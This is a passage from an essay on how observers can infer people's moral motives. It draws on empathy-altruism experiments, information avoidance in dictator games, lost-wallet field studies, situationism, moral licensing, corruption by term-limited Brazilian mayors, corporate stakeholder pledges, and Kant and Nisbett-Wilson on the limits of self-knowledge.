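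These results are weaker than the percentages make them look. The students only said what they would do for people they already knew, and someone who would take in her brother may do so from love or duty, or because her parents would insist. The measure of oneness is also hard to distinguish from a measure of closeness, which the researchers had varied. A student who draws herself and her sister as overlapping circles may only mean that she loves her sister. In the eviction study, the average oneness score tripled between near strangers and relatives, while empathic concern rose by only about half. In a statistical model, whichever measure tracks closeness better will appear to explain the willingness to help.

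Batson replied in the same issue with *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?* (1997), which reports two experiments in which students heard about a young woman in need. Some were told to imagine her feelings and others to stay objective. Some believed that she attended their own university and others a rival one. The students who imagined her feelings helped more, whichever university she attended, and the measures of merging did not explain the difference. Because the experimenters assigned the instructions at random, this is better evidence about what empathy does than a correlation among relatives and strangers.

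In *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, Cialdini's group replied that Batson had failed to measure the plausible alternative explanations properly and to control for them together. They report new data and new analyses of old data in support of oneness, but accept that empathy alone may lead to help that is only a small burden on the helper.

Neither side showed that people mistake another person for themselves, and Cialdini and colleagues say they do not claim this. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, a philosophical paper from 2021, suggests a more believable version, in which the helper sees herself and the other person as members of one group. But help given for that reason is not clearly selfish. A woman who takes in two orphans because she thinks of them as "us" need not be after money, reputation or relief from guilt. If oneness explains all of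 Batson's results, "altruism" may be the wrong word for them, but they still show that a helper may not be seeking her own advantage.

### A replication with mixed results

A more basic doubt is whether the old experiments would give the same results today. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the second study by Fultz and colleagues with 280 undergraduates. They preregistered their plan, putting it on record before they collected the data.

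Each student read a note from a lonely stranger, called Janet for the women and Mark for the men. The experimenters told some students to take the writer's perspective, and they also varied privacy. In the public condition, a research assistant would read the note and the student's answers. In the private condition, only the student would see the note, which then went into a recycling bin. Finally, each student could volunteer to spend up to ten hours with the writer.

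The instructions and the privacy mostly had the intended effects on what students reported feeling and believing, but neither significantly changed how much they volunteered. The best estimate was that taking the writer's perspective raised volunteering by about 9 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of 30 per cent to a rise of about 70 per cent. The replication shows that one common way of creating empathy did not reliably produce more help, but it doesn't show that empathy has no effect on helping. Batson infers the motive from whether the extra help persists when nobody is watching, so his argument only works if there is extra help to begin with.

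Students who said they felt more empathic concern volunteered more. This fits Batson's hypothesis, but the experimenters did not assign these feelings, so the concern may not have caused the volunteering. A generally kind student may report more sympathy and volunteer more hours, and so may a student who wants to seem kind.

The preprint by McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe (2022) concludes that the results "sit uneasily" with the original evidence, while the published article of the same experiment calls them a partially successful replication. Both versions report that the two manipulations failed to change helping and that self-reported empathy predicted it, so they differ in emphasis.

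The preprint and the published article contradict each other on the principle of care, the moral belief that one ought to help people in need. The preprint reports no evidence that people who endorse the principle are altruistically motivated, while the published article reports evidence that their concern for needy strangers is genuine. In the published data, students who endorsed the principle more strongly volunteered more when the decision was private, but hardly more when it was public. This pattern is expected if they care about others even when no one is looking. The researchers changed their statistical method between the original plan and the published analysis, but the result is significant under both methods, so the change doesn't explain the new conclusion. Because the study tested several traits in one sample, the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

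Part of the trouble may lie in the instructions. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined the results of many experiments that used them. Telling people to stay objective reduced their empathic concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings did not significantly increase it compared with giving no instructions. The "high empathy" groups in such experiments were probably reacting much as they would have without instructions, and the "low empathy" groups were suppressing some of their concern.

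Experiments with real money have not settled the matter either. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016) reports that players normally tended to split the money equally, but gave away over 70 per cent of it after seeing the recipient suffer. By contrast, *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game* (2019) found that inducing empathy with a perspective-taking exercise had no effect on generosity. Seeing someone in pain may be more moving than doing such an exercise.

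### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, showed that much of the giving in dictator games depends on the giver knowing exactly how her choice affects the recipient. Such giving may therefore be weaker evidence of concern for others than it looks, even though the giver loses money and the recipient can't pay her back.

In the basic game, a player chose between option A, which gave her $6 and the other person $1, and option B, which gave them $5 each. Most players (74 per cent) chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger could have $4 more. In another version, the player still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know what the other person would get. The other person's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the basic game or reversed, with $5 from A and $1 from B.

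| Option | Payoffs if interests conflict | Payoffs if interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for her, $1 for the other person | $6 for her, $5 for the other person |
| B | $5 for her, $5 for the other person | $5 for her, $1 for the other person |

She could find out which column applied by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44 per cent of players did not click. Among players whose interests conflicted with the other person's, only 38 per cent chose B, about half the rate in the basic game.

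This is hard to explain if the players who chose B in the basic game wanted the other person to have more money. Suppose a player values each dollar for the other person at k times a dollar for herself. In the basic game, B is worth 5 + 5k to her and A is worth 6 + k, so she chooses B if k is more than 1/4. In the other version, if she doesn't click, the other person gets $3 on average whichever option she picks, so she picks A, which is worth 6 + 3k. If she does click, she can choose B when their interests conflict and A when they agree. These choices are worth 5 + 5k and 6 + 5k, and each case is equally likely, so clicking is worth 5.5 + 5k on average. This is more than 6 + 3k exactly when k is more than 1/4. So anyone who cares enough to choose B in the basic game should also want to click.

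The economist Matthew Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, offers a different picture, in which morality works for some people as a constraint. Such a person pursues her own interest but accepts that there are things she may not do to advance it. Suppose her rule forbids taking the extra dollar if this will probably hurt someone. Before she clicks, the chance of harm is only one half, so she may choose A and get $6. If she clicks, half the time she will learn that she has to settle for $5, which lowers her average to $5.50. So she has good reason not to find out whether A would hurt someone, even though she follows her rule faithfully.

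A person with a moral preference is glad to learn that someone needs her help, because she can then give it, while a person under a moral constraint may be sorry to learn it. Both will choose B in the basic game, where they can see the consequences, but only the person under a constraint has a reason not to press the button that reveals them.

It is less clear whether the second person has a moral motive at all. She may sincerely want to avoid doing wrong but have an indulgent idea of what counts as wrong. Or she may only want to avoid feeling like a cheat, which is a wish for her own comfort. Batson found a similar interest in appearances in people who flipped a coin to assign tasks fairly, then took the better task however it landed. Rabin's model explains why someone would avoid the information, but not why she accepts the constraint.

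In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 56 results from experiments of this kind, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40 per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could remain ignorant than when the experimenter told them the consequences.

These two figures give a rough idea of how many people use ignorance as an excuse. If everyone who avoids the information takes the selfish option, and everyone who looks behaves as they would have if someone had told them, the fall of 15.6 points must come from the 40 per cent who avoided looking. About four in ten of those who avoided looking would then have been generous if they had known, and the other six would have been selfish anyway. Not looking is therefore a sign of weak or conditional concern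 for others, but it doesn't show what any particular person would have done if they had known.

Someone may also not press the button because she is in a hurry or isn't curious. Vu and colleagues tried to separate this from excuse-making by comparing people who chose to find out with people who were simply told. Those who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more likely to be generous, as one would expect if less generous people had avoided the information. A generous act is therefore better evidence of a moral motive when the person chose to learn how it would affect others than when she was simply told.

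### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know that researchers will look at their choices, even when the choices are anonymous. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, avoided this by handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or similar place, said he had found it in the street, and hurried off. The wallets were transparent cases, so the employee could see what was inside. Each held a grocery list, a key and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone wrote to the owner.

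This experiment adds a selfish reason to be dishonest, rather than taking away a selfish reason to be honest. Employees reported 51 per cent of the wallets with money and 40 per cent of those without. If they were honest only when they had little to gain by dishonesty, they should have reported fewer of the wallets with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tried a larger sum of about $94. Employees there reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one. Neither the economists nor the members of the public who were asked to predict the results expected this.

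The employees may have cared about the owner, who loses more when the wallet holds more. Cohn and colleagues tested this in the same three countries by leaving the key out of some wallets that contained money. A key is valuable to its owner and useless to anyone else, so leaving it out reduced the owner's loss without changing the finder's temptation. Employees reported wallets without a key 9 percentage points less often. This is the best evidence in the study that some of them acted out of concern for someone else.

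The results also suggest a motive other than concern for the owner. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues think that many finders did not want to see themselves as thieves. This concern for self-image can make someone honest even if he doesn't care about the owner. It is harder to explain the key's effect this way, though a finder may also think worse of himself for keeping a stranger's key.

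Fear of being caught is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found no sign that cameras, bystanders or laws about lost property accounted for the pattern. But an email is an imperfect measure of honesty, because an employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back is counted as not reporting it, the same as one who took the money.

### Telling motives apart when behaviour is the same

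All these experiments infer a motive from a difference in behaviour. In *The Brain's Functional Network Architecture Reveals Human Motives* (2016), Hein, Morishima and colleagues created two motives that produce the same behaviour and looked instead for a difference in the brain.

Participants lay in a scanner and made choices about money, some of which would help a partner at their own expense. To arouse empathy, the experimenters let a participant see her partner receive painful shocks. To arouse reciprocity, the wish to return a favour, they had the partner give up money to spare the participant from shocks. Participants were about equally generous in the two cases, and more generous than towards a partner who had neither received shocks nor done them a favour. An observer could not have told from the choices alone whether a participant was acting from empathy or reciprocity.

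The scans showed activity in the same brain regions under both motives, but connectivity, meaning how activity in one region influenced activity in another, differed. Empathy strengthened the influence of the anterior cingulate cortex on the anterior insula, two regions that respond to other people's pain. Reciprocity strengthened the influence of the insula on the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. A computer program could use these patterns to identify, better than chance, which of the two motives the experimenters had aroused.

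So inspecting an agent can add something that conduct leaves out, but interpreting the results still depends on knowing about conduct and circumstances. The program could learn to recognise empathy from the connections only because the experimenters had already created empathy in some cases and reciprocity in others, and knew which was which. To recognise a moral motive in the same way, researchers would need examples in which they already knew that the motive was moral, and they would have to get these from experiments like Batson's, which are themselves disputed.

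Hein and colleagues' labels also identify only what prompted a participant's generosity, not her ultimate goal. A participant who returns a favour may be grateful and want her partner to do well, or she may dislike feeling indebted. One who responds to her partner's pain may want it to stop for the partner's sake or for her own.

### From groups to individuals

Even if we accept Batson's interpretation of the first Elaine experiment, the experiment shows little about why any particular woman helped. When escape was easy, ten of the 11 women who felt more empathy took Elaine's place, compared with two of the 11 who felt less. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about two of the ten would have helped without the extra empathy, for whatever reasons moved the two in the other group, and the other eight or so helped because of the extra empathy. But the experiment doesn't show which of the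 ten those eight were.

The difficulty arises because the experimenters put each woman in only one situation and learned about motives by comparing her group with another. In the wallet study, the key raised the reporting rate by 9 percentage points, so some employees reported a wallet because it held a key, but most of those who reported a wallet with a key would have done so without it. Each employee saw only one wallet, so we can't tell which employees the key influenced.

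A group result can still help an observer judge an individual. She can learn from it how common a motive is among people in that situation, which gives her a starting probability. She can also learn which changes in the situation would separate people who have the motive from those who don't. If she then sees the person with and without such a change, as Frank saw Suzie before and after lunch, she has evidence about that person. Experimenters seldom arrange this, partly because someone who has already been through the Elaine experiment will be suspicious of a similar one.

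## Records of conduct over time and across situations

An observer who follows one person for years sees her in many situations, including some where honesty benefits her and others where it costs her money. A record of what she did helps only if a person's conduct in one situation predicts her conduct in others, and psychologists have argued for almost a century about how well it does.

### How consistent people are

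Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of American schoolchildren and published the results as *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928–1930). They gave the children chances to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of being caught. In one test, they secretly recorded each child's answers to an exercise, then returned the papers with an answer key and asked the children to mark their own work. They counted any changed answer as cheating. In other tests, a child could peek during a puzzle meant to be done with eyes closed, add to a score after time was up, or pocket a coin.

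Honesty in one test correlated with honesty in another at about 0.23 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half the children were honest in each test, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 62% of those honest in one test were also honest in another, compared with 38% of those who cheated. Children were more consistent when the tests were alike. Copying from a key on one test correlated at about 0.7 with copying from a key on another, but only at about 0.3 with adding to a score. Hartshorne and May concluded that children do not have a general trait of honesty, only habits of behaving honestly in particular situations.

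The psychologist Walter Mischel reached a similar conclusion about personality as a whole in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that measures of a trait seldom correlated above 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. Small changes in a situation could also have large effects. In a 1973 study, John Darley and Daniel Batson had seminary students walk past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a short talk. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late.

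Philosophers call the resulting view situationism. John Doris, one of its main defenders, begins *Character and Consistency* by observing that we use traits to explain and predict what people do, as when we say a man acted courageously because he is brave. Doris thinks the evidence does not support such broad traits. People may have narrow ones, such as honesty in marking their own spelling tests, and these may last for years, but we can infer little from them about what the same people would do with someone else's money.

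Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists were expecting too much of single acts. A single act is a poor measure of how someone generally behaves, just as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. When Epstein averaged people's conduct over many days, he found that the differences between them were stable. William Fleeson (2001) had people report several times a day how they were behaving. Each person's behavior varied widely from hour to hour, but their average was similar from one week to the next.

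Averaging over several acts raises the correlation, and Hartshorne and May's own figure can be used to calculate by how much. If any two acts correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of n acts correlate at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). An average of n acts correlates with one further act at r√n/√(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.23, these formulas give the following results.

| Acts in the record | Correlation with another record of the same length | Correlation with one further act |
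|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The two sides were right about different predictions. Twenty-five acts are an excellent guide to how someone will behave on average over the next 25, but no record, however long, would correlate above about 0.48 with a single further act. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, argues that the average is usually what we want to know, for example when we choose a roommate or an employee. This is true of a roommate, whom we will see every day, but less true of a trustee who will have one opportunity to steal everything in the account.

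Later research found some consistency in moral conduct even between fairly different tasks. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people who played economic games for money. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others and to put more effort into helping outside the games. A person's decisions about four months apart correlated as strongly as decisions in different games. Peysakhovich and colleagues call this stable willingness to give something up for someone else's benefit the "cooperative phenotype". However, cooperators were no more likely than others to pay to punish people who broke the rules, which can also look public-spirited.

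Consistency also appears where people have no reason to fear exposure. In some studies, participants roll a die in private and report the result, and some numbers pay more than others. Nobody can tell whether a particular participant lied, but researchers can tell from the totals that some did. *Cheating to benefit others* (Thielmann, 2023) reviews evidence that people who score higher on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, cheat less in such tasks. The correlation is medium-sized and holds across different sums of money and degrees of anonymity. So fear of getting caught does not fully explain why some people are steadily more honest than others.

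### Why a steady record is ambiguous

A lifelong dread of feeling guilty can make someone act well as consistently as a moral motive would, so a stable disposition to act well isn't enough to show a moral motive. Conduct may also be consistent because the incentives stay the same. An accountant whose books an auditor checks every spring may keep them honestly for twenty years, but that record is almost no evidence of what he would do without an audit. Situationists would add that his honesty may be limited to situations in which he is audited.

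Someone with a moral motive may have an uneven record. Anna and Ben are nurses on the same ward. Ben has taken every extra shift offered for three years. Anna takes one when a colleague's child is ill and refuses when a colleague wants to watch the football. Counting shifts makes Ben look more consistent and more helpful. But Anna responds consistently to how much her colleagues need help, while Ben may be responding to the overtime pay. Similarly, a late seminary student who hurries past a man in a doorway may be callous, or he may be thinking of the people waiting for him.

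The unevenness can be evidence too. Mischel, whose book had started the dispute, later worked with Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright on a study of children at a summer camp. They found that two children could be equally aggressive overall but in different circumstances, one when other children teased him and the other when an adult warned him. Each child's pattern was fairly stable over the summer. To identify a person's motive, an observer should therefore look for what changes along with her conduct. Anna's pattern suggests concern for colleagues because it follows their need. If it followed which colleagues were about to be promoted, it would suggest a different motive.

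Need and advantage often change together, though. Ben's extra shifts may be best paid on the nights when the ward is short of staff. An observer learns most when one changes and the other doesn't. If the hospital stops paying for overtime while the ward stays as short of nurses as before, we will learn more about Ben from the next few months than from the previous three years.

### When a good act leads to a worse one

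Good acts may also complicate the record by affecting later conduct. Moral licensing is a tendency to behave worse after doing something good. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller demonstrated it in 2001 by letting some people reject openly prejudiced statements, after which these people were more willing than others to give discriminatory answers in an imaginary hiring decision. If licensing were common and strong, a good deed would be a reason to expect worse conduct from the same person next time, and it would be a mistake for an observer to add up good deeds.

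Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why people sometimes behave worse after a good deed. One is that the deed earns them moral credit, which they can draw on later without feeling that they are bad people. The other is that it serves as a credential, making the next act look less suspect. Someone who has just condemned sexism may think that nobody, herself included, will suspect her of it when she prefers the male candidate. In both explanations, people are moved by image concern, the wish to look good to others or to themselves. But someone could also ease off after a good deed because she thinks she has done her fair share, which is not an unreasonable view of what morality requires.

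The moral licensing effect is smaller than it first seemed. Monin and Miller reported a difference of 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally vary), but a large replication across many laboratories found 0.15. Two early meta-analyses, which combined the results of many experiments, put the average at a little over 0.3. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for journals being more likely to publish positive results. One method reduced the effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and another reduced it to 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

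Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, object that the early meta-analyses also counted only experiments whose designers expected licensing. Research on the foot-in-the-door technique has found the opposite effect, in which a person who agrees to a small request, such as helping to promote a blood drive, becomes more likely to agree to a larger one, such as giving blood. Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds of experiment, with 217 results from 31,242 participants.

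Licensing was reliable only in experiments that measured bad conduct afterwards, such as cheating. The effect was 0.25, which means that about 60 per cent of people who had first done something good behaved worse than the average person who had not. Experiments that measured good conduct afterwards, such as donating, showed no reliable licensing. In the foot-in-the-door experiments, one good act made another more likely, with an effect of 0.44. A separate analysis of 132 results found that after doing something bad, people did more good than they otherwise would, with an effect of 0.27. Ferguson and colleagues say that no current theory readily explains this combination of results.

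Whether other people are watching may matter. Ferguson and colleagues cite individual experiments in which the result depended on whether people performed the first act, or the second, in public or in private. In one, Kirk Kristofferson and colleagues (2014) studied token support for a cause, such as wearing a ribbon or signing a petition. People who had shown support in private were more willing to give real help afterwards, but those who had shown it in public were not, perhaps because they had already made the impression they wanted. On this evidence, a good deed done in private is a better sign of what someone will do next than one done in public, and it is also harder to explain as a bid for reputation.

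The licensing experiments shouldn't make an observer discount good records in general. The experimenters randomly assigned people to do or recall something good, to learn how this affected them. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to do good deeds, and those who do them differ from those who don't. A woman who volunteers every week may be slightly more inclined to cut corners afterwards than she would have been otherwise, but still much less inclined than a neighbour who never volunteers.

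### Mayors who cannot run again

Under a term limit, an officeholder's selfish reasons for honesty change on a known date. A mayor who can run again has to consider what voters will think of him, while one in his final term has less reason to. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used this difference to study corruption in Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row.

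In one model, an honest mayor always serves the voters. A corrupt mayor serves them in his first term only if a second term is worth more to him than what he could steal now, and he always steals in his second. Suppose half of new mayors are honest, and 60 per cent of the corrupt ones behave well in their first term. If voters re-elect everyone who behaved well, 62.5 per cent of re-elected mayors are honest, up from half. Yet the share of mayors who steal rises from 20 per cent in the first term to 37.5 per cent in the second. Good conduct in a first term is only about 1.7 times as likely from an honest mayor as from a corrupt one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6). Good conduct in a second term would prove a mayor honest, but only because the model leaves out every other reason a corrupt mayor might have to behave.

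To test the model, Ferraz and Finan used a federal programme that chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. The programme began in 2003 but covered spending from 2001 onwards, so mayors could not have known about these audits during about the first two years examined. Ferraz and Finan read the reports on 476 municipalities and added up the money involved in rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated prices. In one town, officials posted calls for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to respond in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

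Corruption involved 5.5 per cent of audited funds under first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under second-term mayors. Once Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences between the mayors, the towns, the states and the dates of the audits, the gap grew from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

First-term and second-term mayors differ in other ways, because nobody assigned second terms at random. Towns that re-elect their mayors may tolerate corruption more. Re-elected mayors may be better at politics, and perhaps also at stealing. They have also had four more years to learn how to steal and whom to involve. Ferraz and Finan tried to account for each of these differences by changing which first-term mayors they compared with the second-term ones.

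| Comparison | What it is meant to rule out | Gap in corruption (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Towns where the previous mayor only just won or only just lost re-election | Differences between towns | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| First-term mayors who later won re-election | Differences in political ability | 4.0 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | Experience as mayor | 3.8 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or a local legislator | Political experience in general | 2.7 |

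The gap is at least as large in all of these comparisons as in the main one, but some estimates are imprecise. The margin of error includes zero in the most flexible analysis of close elections and in the comparison with former mayors and legislators. The figure of 4.0 is probably too high, because voters who read the audits before the 2004 election turned against corrupt mayors, so those re-elected were unusually honest. When Ferraz and Finan instead predicted who would have won without the audits, the gap was 3.4 points.

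They accept that they cannot fully exclude learning, but offer a further argument against it. The auditors also found violations that voters were unlikely to notice or care about, such as contracts with too few bidders, badly stored medicine and school lunches past their expiry date. First- and second-term mayors committed these at about the same rate. If mayors were simply learning to be corrupt, these violations should have increased along with the corruption, whereas mayors worried about re-election would have reason to restrain themselves only where voters might notice. The argument is suggestive, but much of this mismanagement was probably incompetence, which neither explanation addresses.

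Some first-term mayors probably behave better than they would if they could not run again. Like the wallet experiment, the study does not identify which ones. A clean second term does not prove that a mayor acts from conscience either. About 12 per cent of the second-term mayors won the office again in 2008, after the required break, and some ran for higher office. Others may have feared prosecution. The gap between first- and second-term mayors was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, perhaps because mayors there have reason to be careful even when they are not seeking votes. A clean second term is therefore the strongest evidence of conscience when the mayor is retiring and the town has no local media or public prosecutor.

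### Corporate pledges and later conduct

Companies announce what they intend to do, and an observer can compare the announcement with their conduct before and after. The most studied case is a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. Since 1997 it had held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*, committing to deliver value to all "stakeholders", meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

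Signing required almost nothing of a company, so a signature alone was poor evidence of its motive. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined the documents of more than 130 signatory companies over the following two years for signs that they meant to change anything. Most companies that updated their governance guidelines kept a commitment to put shareholders first. When shareholders proposed steps to implement the statement, most companies replied that signing it did not require any changes, and none accepted that it did. Directors' pay remained closely tied to share value. Bebchuk and Tallarita had already found that nearly all the chief executives signed without asking their boards for approval, which would be odd if they thought they were changing the company's purpose.

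This evidence covers only company documents, and a company can treat its workers well without mentioning them in its guidelines. Company lawyers also have reason to deny that a public statement creates obligations, whatever the chief executive intends. And the Business Roundtable itself says that the best chief executives had long been running their companies this way and signed partly to describe it better. If so, they had little to change. We would expect to find no new rules at a company that was already keeping the promise, as well as at one that never meant to keep it.

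To tell these apart, we need to know how the companies behaved before they signed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 publicly traded signatories with other companies, weighted to match them in size and industry. They used records of penalties from federal agencies, including those that enforce laws on pollution, workplace safety and wages. Before the statement, signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no lower and by some measures higher. They also spent more on lobbying, received more in government subsidies and were more likely to oppose resolutions from their shareholders. After signing, the signatories did not improve relative to the other companies.

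The results count against the claim that the signatories were already exemplary, and they don't support the idea that the signatories were promising to reform. But penalties measure conduct imperfectly, since they depend on where inspectors look as well as on what companies do. The study also covers only a short period after the statement, much of it during the pandemic, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal say that the companies may still improve. A company that breaks more laws than its peers might also sign because it wants to do better, and then find that it can't do so quickly.

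Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher ESG scores (commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record), both when they signed and later.

Both pairs of researchers find that signatories have higher ESG scores, but they disagree about what the scores measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal argue that the scores mostly reflect how much a company chooses to disclose, and do not track its violations or emissions. If they are right, a company that publishes long reports on its treatment of workers will score well even if it underpays them. The scores would then be a weak check on the company's pledge, because both depend on what the company says about itself.

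Leaving Russia is better evidence, because it could mean giving up a profitable business and it came after the pledge, when companies had a real choice to make. But customers, journalists and governments were watching closely, so leaving may have been the more profitable choice for a company with a famous brand and little Russian revenue. The most informative decisions would be those of companies that stood to lose a lot in Russia and that few people in the West had heard of.

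Even a clear result would not settle whose motive it was evidence about. A chief executive may sincerely want to treat workers better but be unable to get the board to pay for it. Chief executives also leave, and a successor may not regard a predecessor's pledge as their own. When a company drops or rewrites a promise, as the AI company Anthropic did with its safety pledge in 2026, an observer has to find out whether the moral reasons for the promise had changed or only what the company would have to give up to keep it.

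## Agents' own accounts of their motives, and self-deception

When an agent's conduct leaves his motive unclear, an observer can ask him why he acted. Kant thought that even an honest agent could not be sure of the answer. In the *Groundwork*, he says that we sometimes examine ourselves and find no motive except duty that could have moved us to make a sacrifice, though the real cause may have been a hidden impulse of self-love. We like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have, and Kant says that even "the most strenuous self-examination" cannot fully uncover the hidden ones.

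Twelve years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant made self-knowledge the first of all duties to oneself. He tells each of us to find out whether our heart is good or evil and whether the source of our actions is pure. He seems to demand knowledge that he has said we cannot have, even though he also held that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

### Two readings of Kant

Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes two obstacles to self-knowledge. We cannot observe our own character directly, and we are prone to deceive ourselves in our own favour. Kant suggests getting around the first obstacle by looking at conduct. Someone whose behaviour has steadily improved for years may infer, though not with certainty, that his change of heart was real. But he is judging his own conduct, and he has an interest in judging it favourably. Ware's example is Oscar Wilde's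 Dorian Gray, who spares a girl from scandal and feels sure that he has reformed, but later decides that he did it out of vanity and curiosity.

Ware's solution is that the duty requires less than it seems to. According to Kant, a person can be mistaken about what her duty was, but not about whether she stopped to consider it. Ware concludes that she can know whether she has carefully examined her conduct, even though she can't know that her motives were pure.

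Halper argues in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* that careful self-examination seems to be part of having a good character, so a person who knew she had done it would have some evidence that her character was good. Halper proposes that Kant denies only that we can know we acted from duty, which leaves open that we can know when we failed to. This fits Kant's reason for doubt, which is that no theory explains how a purely moral principle can cause an act in the physical world, since selfish acts don't raise that difficulty. On this reading, the duty to know oneself is mainly a duty to find out one's own failings.

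Halper borrows an example from the philosopher Emer O'Hagan. A woman believes she ought to help people who are struggling. She sees her colleague Ted trying to open his office door while carrying a load of books and a mug of hot coffee, and notices that she will miss the lift if she stops. It suddenly seems to her that she owes Ted nothing, since he would never go out of his way for her. Halper thinks the woman can recognise on reflection that she was being selfish. This may be painful, because people hide their failings from themselves, but Kant's theory doesn't rule it out.

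If Ware is right, an agent who says she has searched her conscience gives evidence of her diligence but not of her motive. If Halper is right, we have more reason to believe an agent who says she acted for money than one who says she acted because it was right. We can also support this second claim without relying on Kant, because a selfish agent usually gains more by claiming a moral motive than a moral agent gains by claiming a selfish one.

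Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self-opacity*, argues that Kant was not so pessimistic. On Berg's reading, acting from duty involves being conscious that the moral law determines one's will, so Kant can't have meant that we never know when we act from duty. Halper replies that a person may feel respect for the moral law while she acts without that respect being what moves her. His reply applies well beyond Kant. A donor may be aware that she is thinking about hungry children as she writes a cheque, and still be wrong when she says that she gave because of them. Her claim is about what caused her to give, and psychologists have tried to test such claims.

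### Lying, lacking access and self-deception

Suppose a manager promotes a friend over a better candidate and says that she chose on merit. She may be lying, knowing that she did her friend a favour. She may lack access to what moved her, perhaps because his familiar manner made his answers sound more sensible without her noticing. Or she may have deceived herself. She would hate to think that she was unfair, so she searched her friend's record for strengths and his rival's for faults until she believed that he was better. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the psychological research, likewise distinguishes things people don't know about themselves because they would rather not know from things they can't access in their own minds.

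The manager can deceive herself without ever having believed the truth or planned to hide it. A biased search can leave her with the flattering belief she wanted, and she is self-deceived if that belief is false and she holds it because she wants to. Her case avoids the puzzle that philosophers have found when they model self-deception on deceiving someone else, which would require her to know the truth while believing the opposite, and to be fooled by a scheme she knew about. People can do something similar to the manager's biased search by avoiding information, like the players who chose not to find out whether their choice would hurt someone.

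A test of sincerity, such as a lie detector, can expose a lie but not the other two errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 in 100 managers who chose on merit say so. Of 100 managers who favoured a friend, 30 admit it, 30 lie, and 40 sincerely but wrongly say that they chose on merit. A manager's claim to have chosen on merit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. If a perfect lie detector shows that she believes her claim, the ratio rises to 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. An observer who started with a probability of 0.30 that she chose on merit would raise it to about 0.37 after hearing the claim, and to about 0.50 after learning that it was sincere.

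### What people can report about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't tell what influenced their behaviour. In their best-known study, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

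In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs made them about twice as likely to give the answers Nisbett and Wilson were trying to prompt, such as "Tide". The students could remember the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

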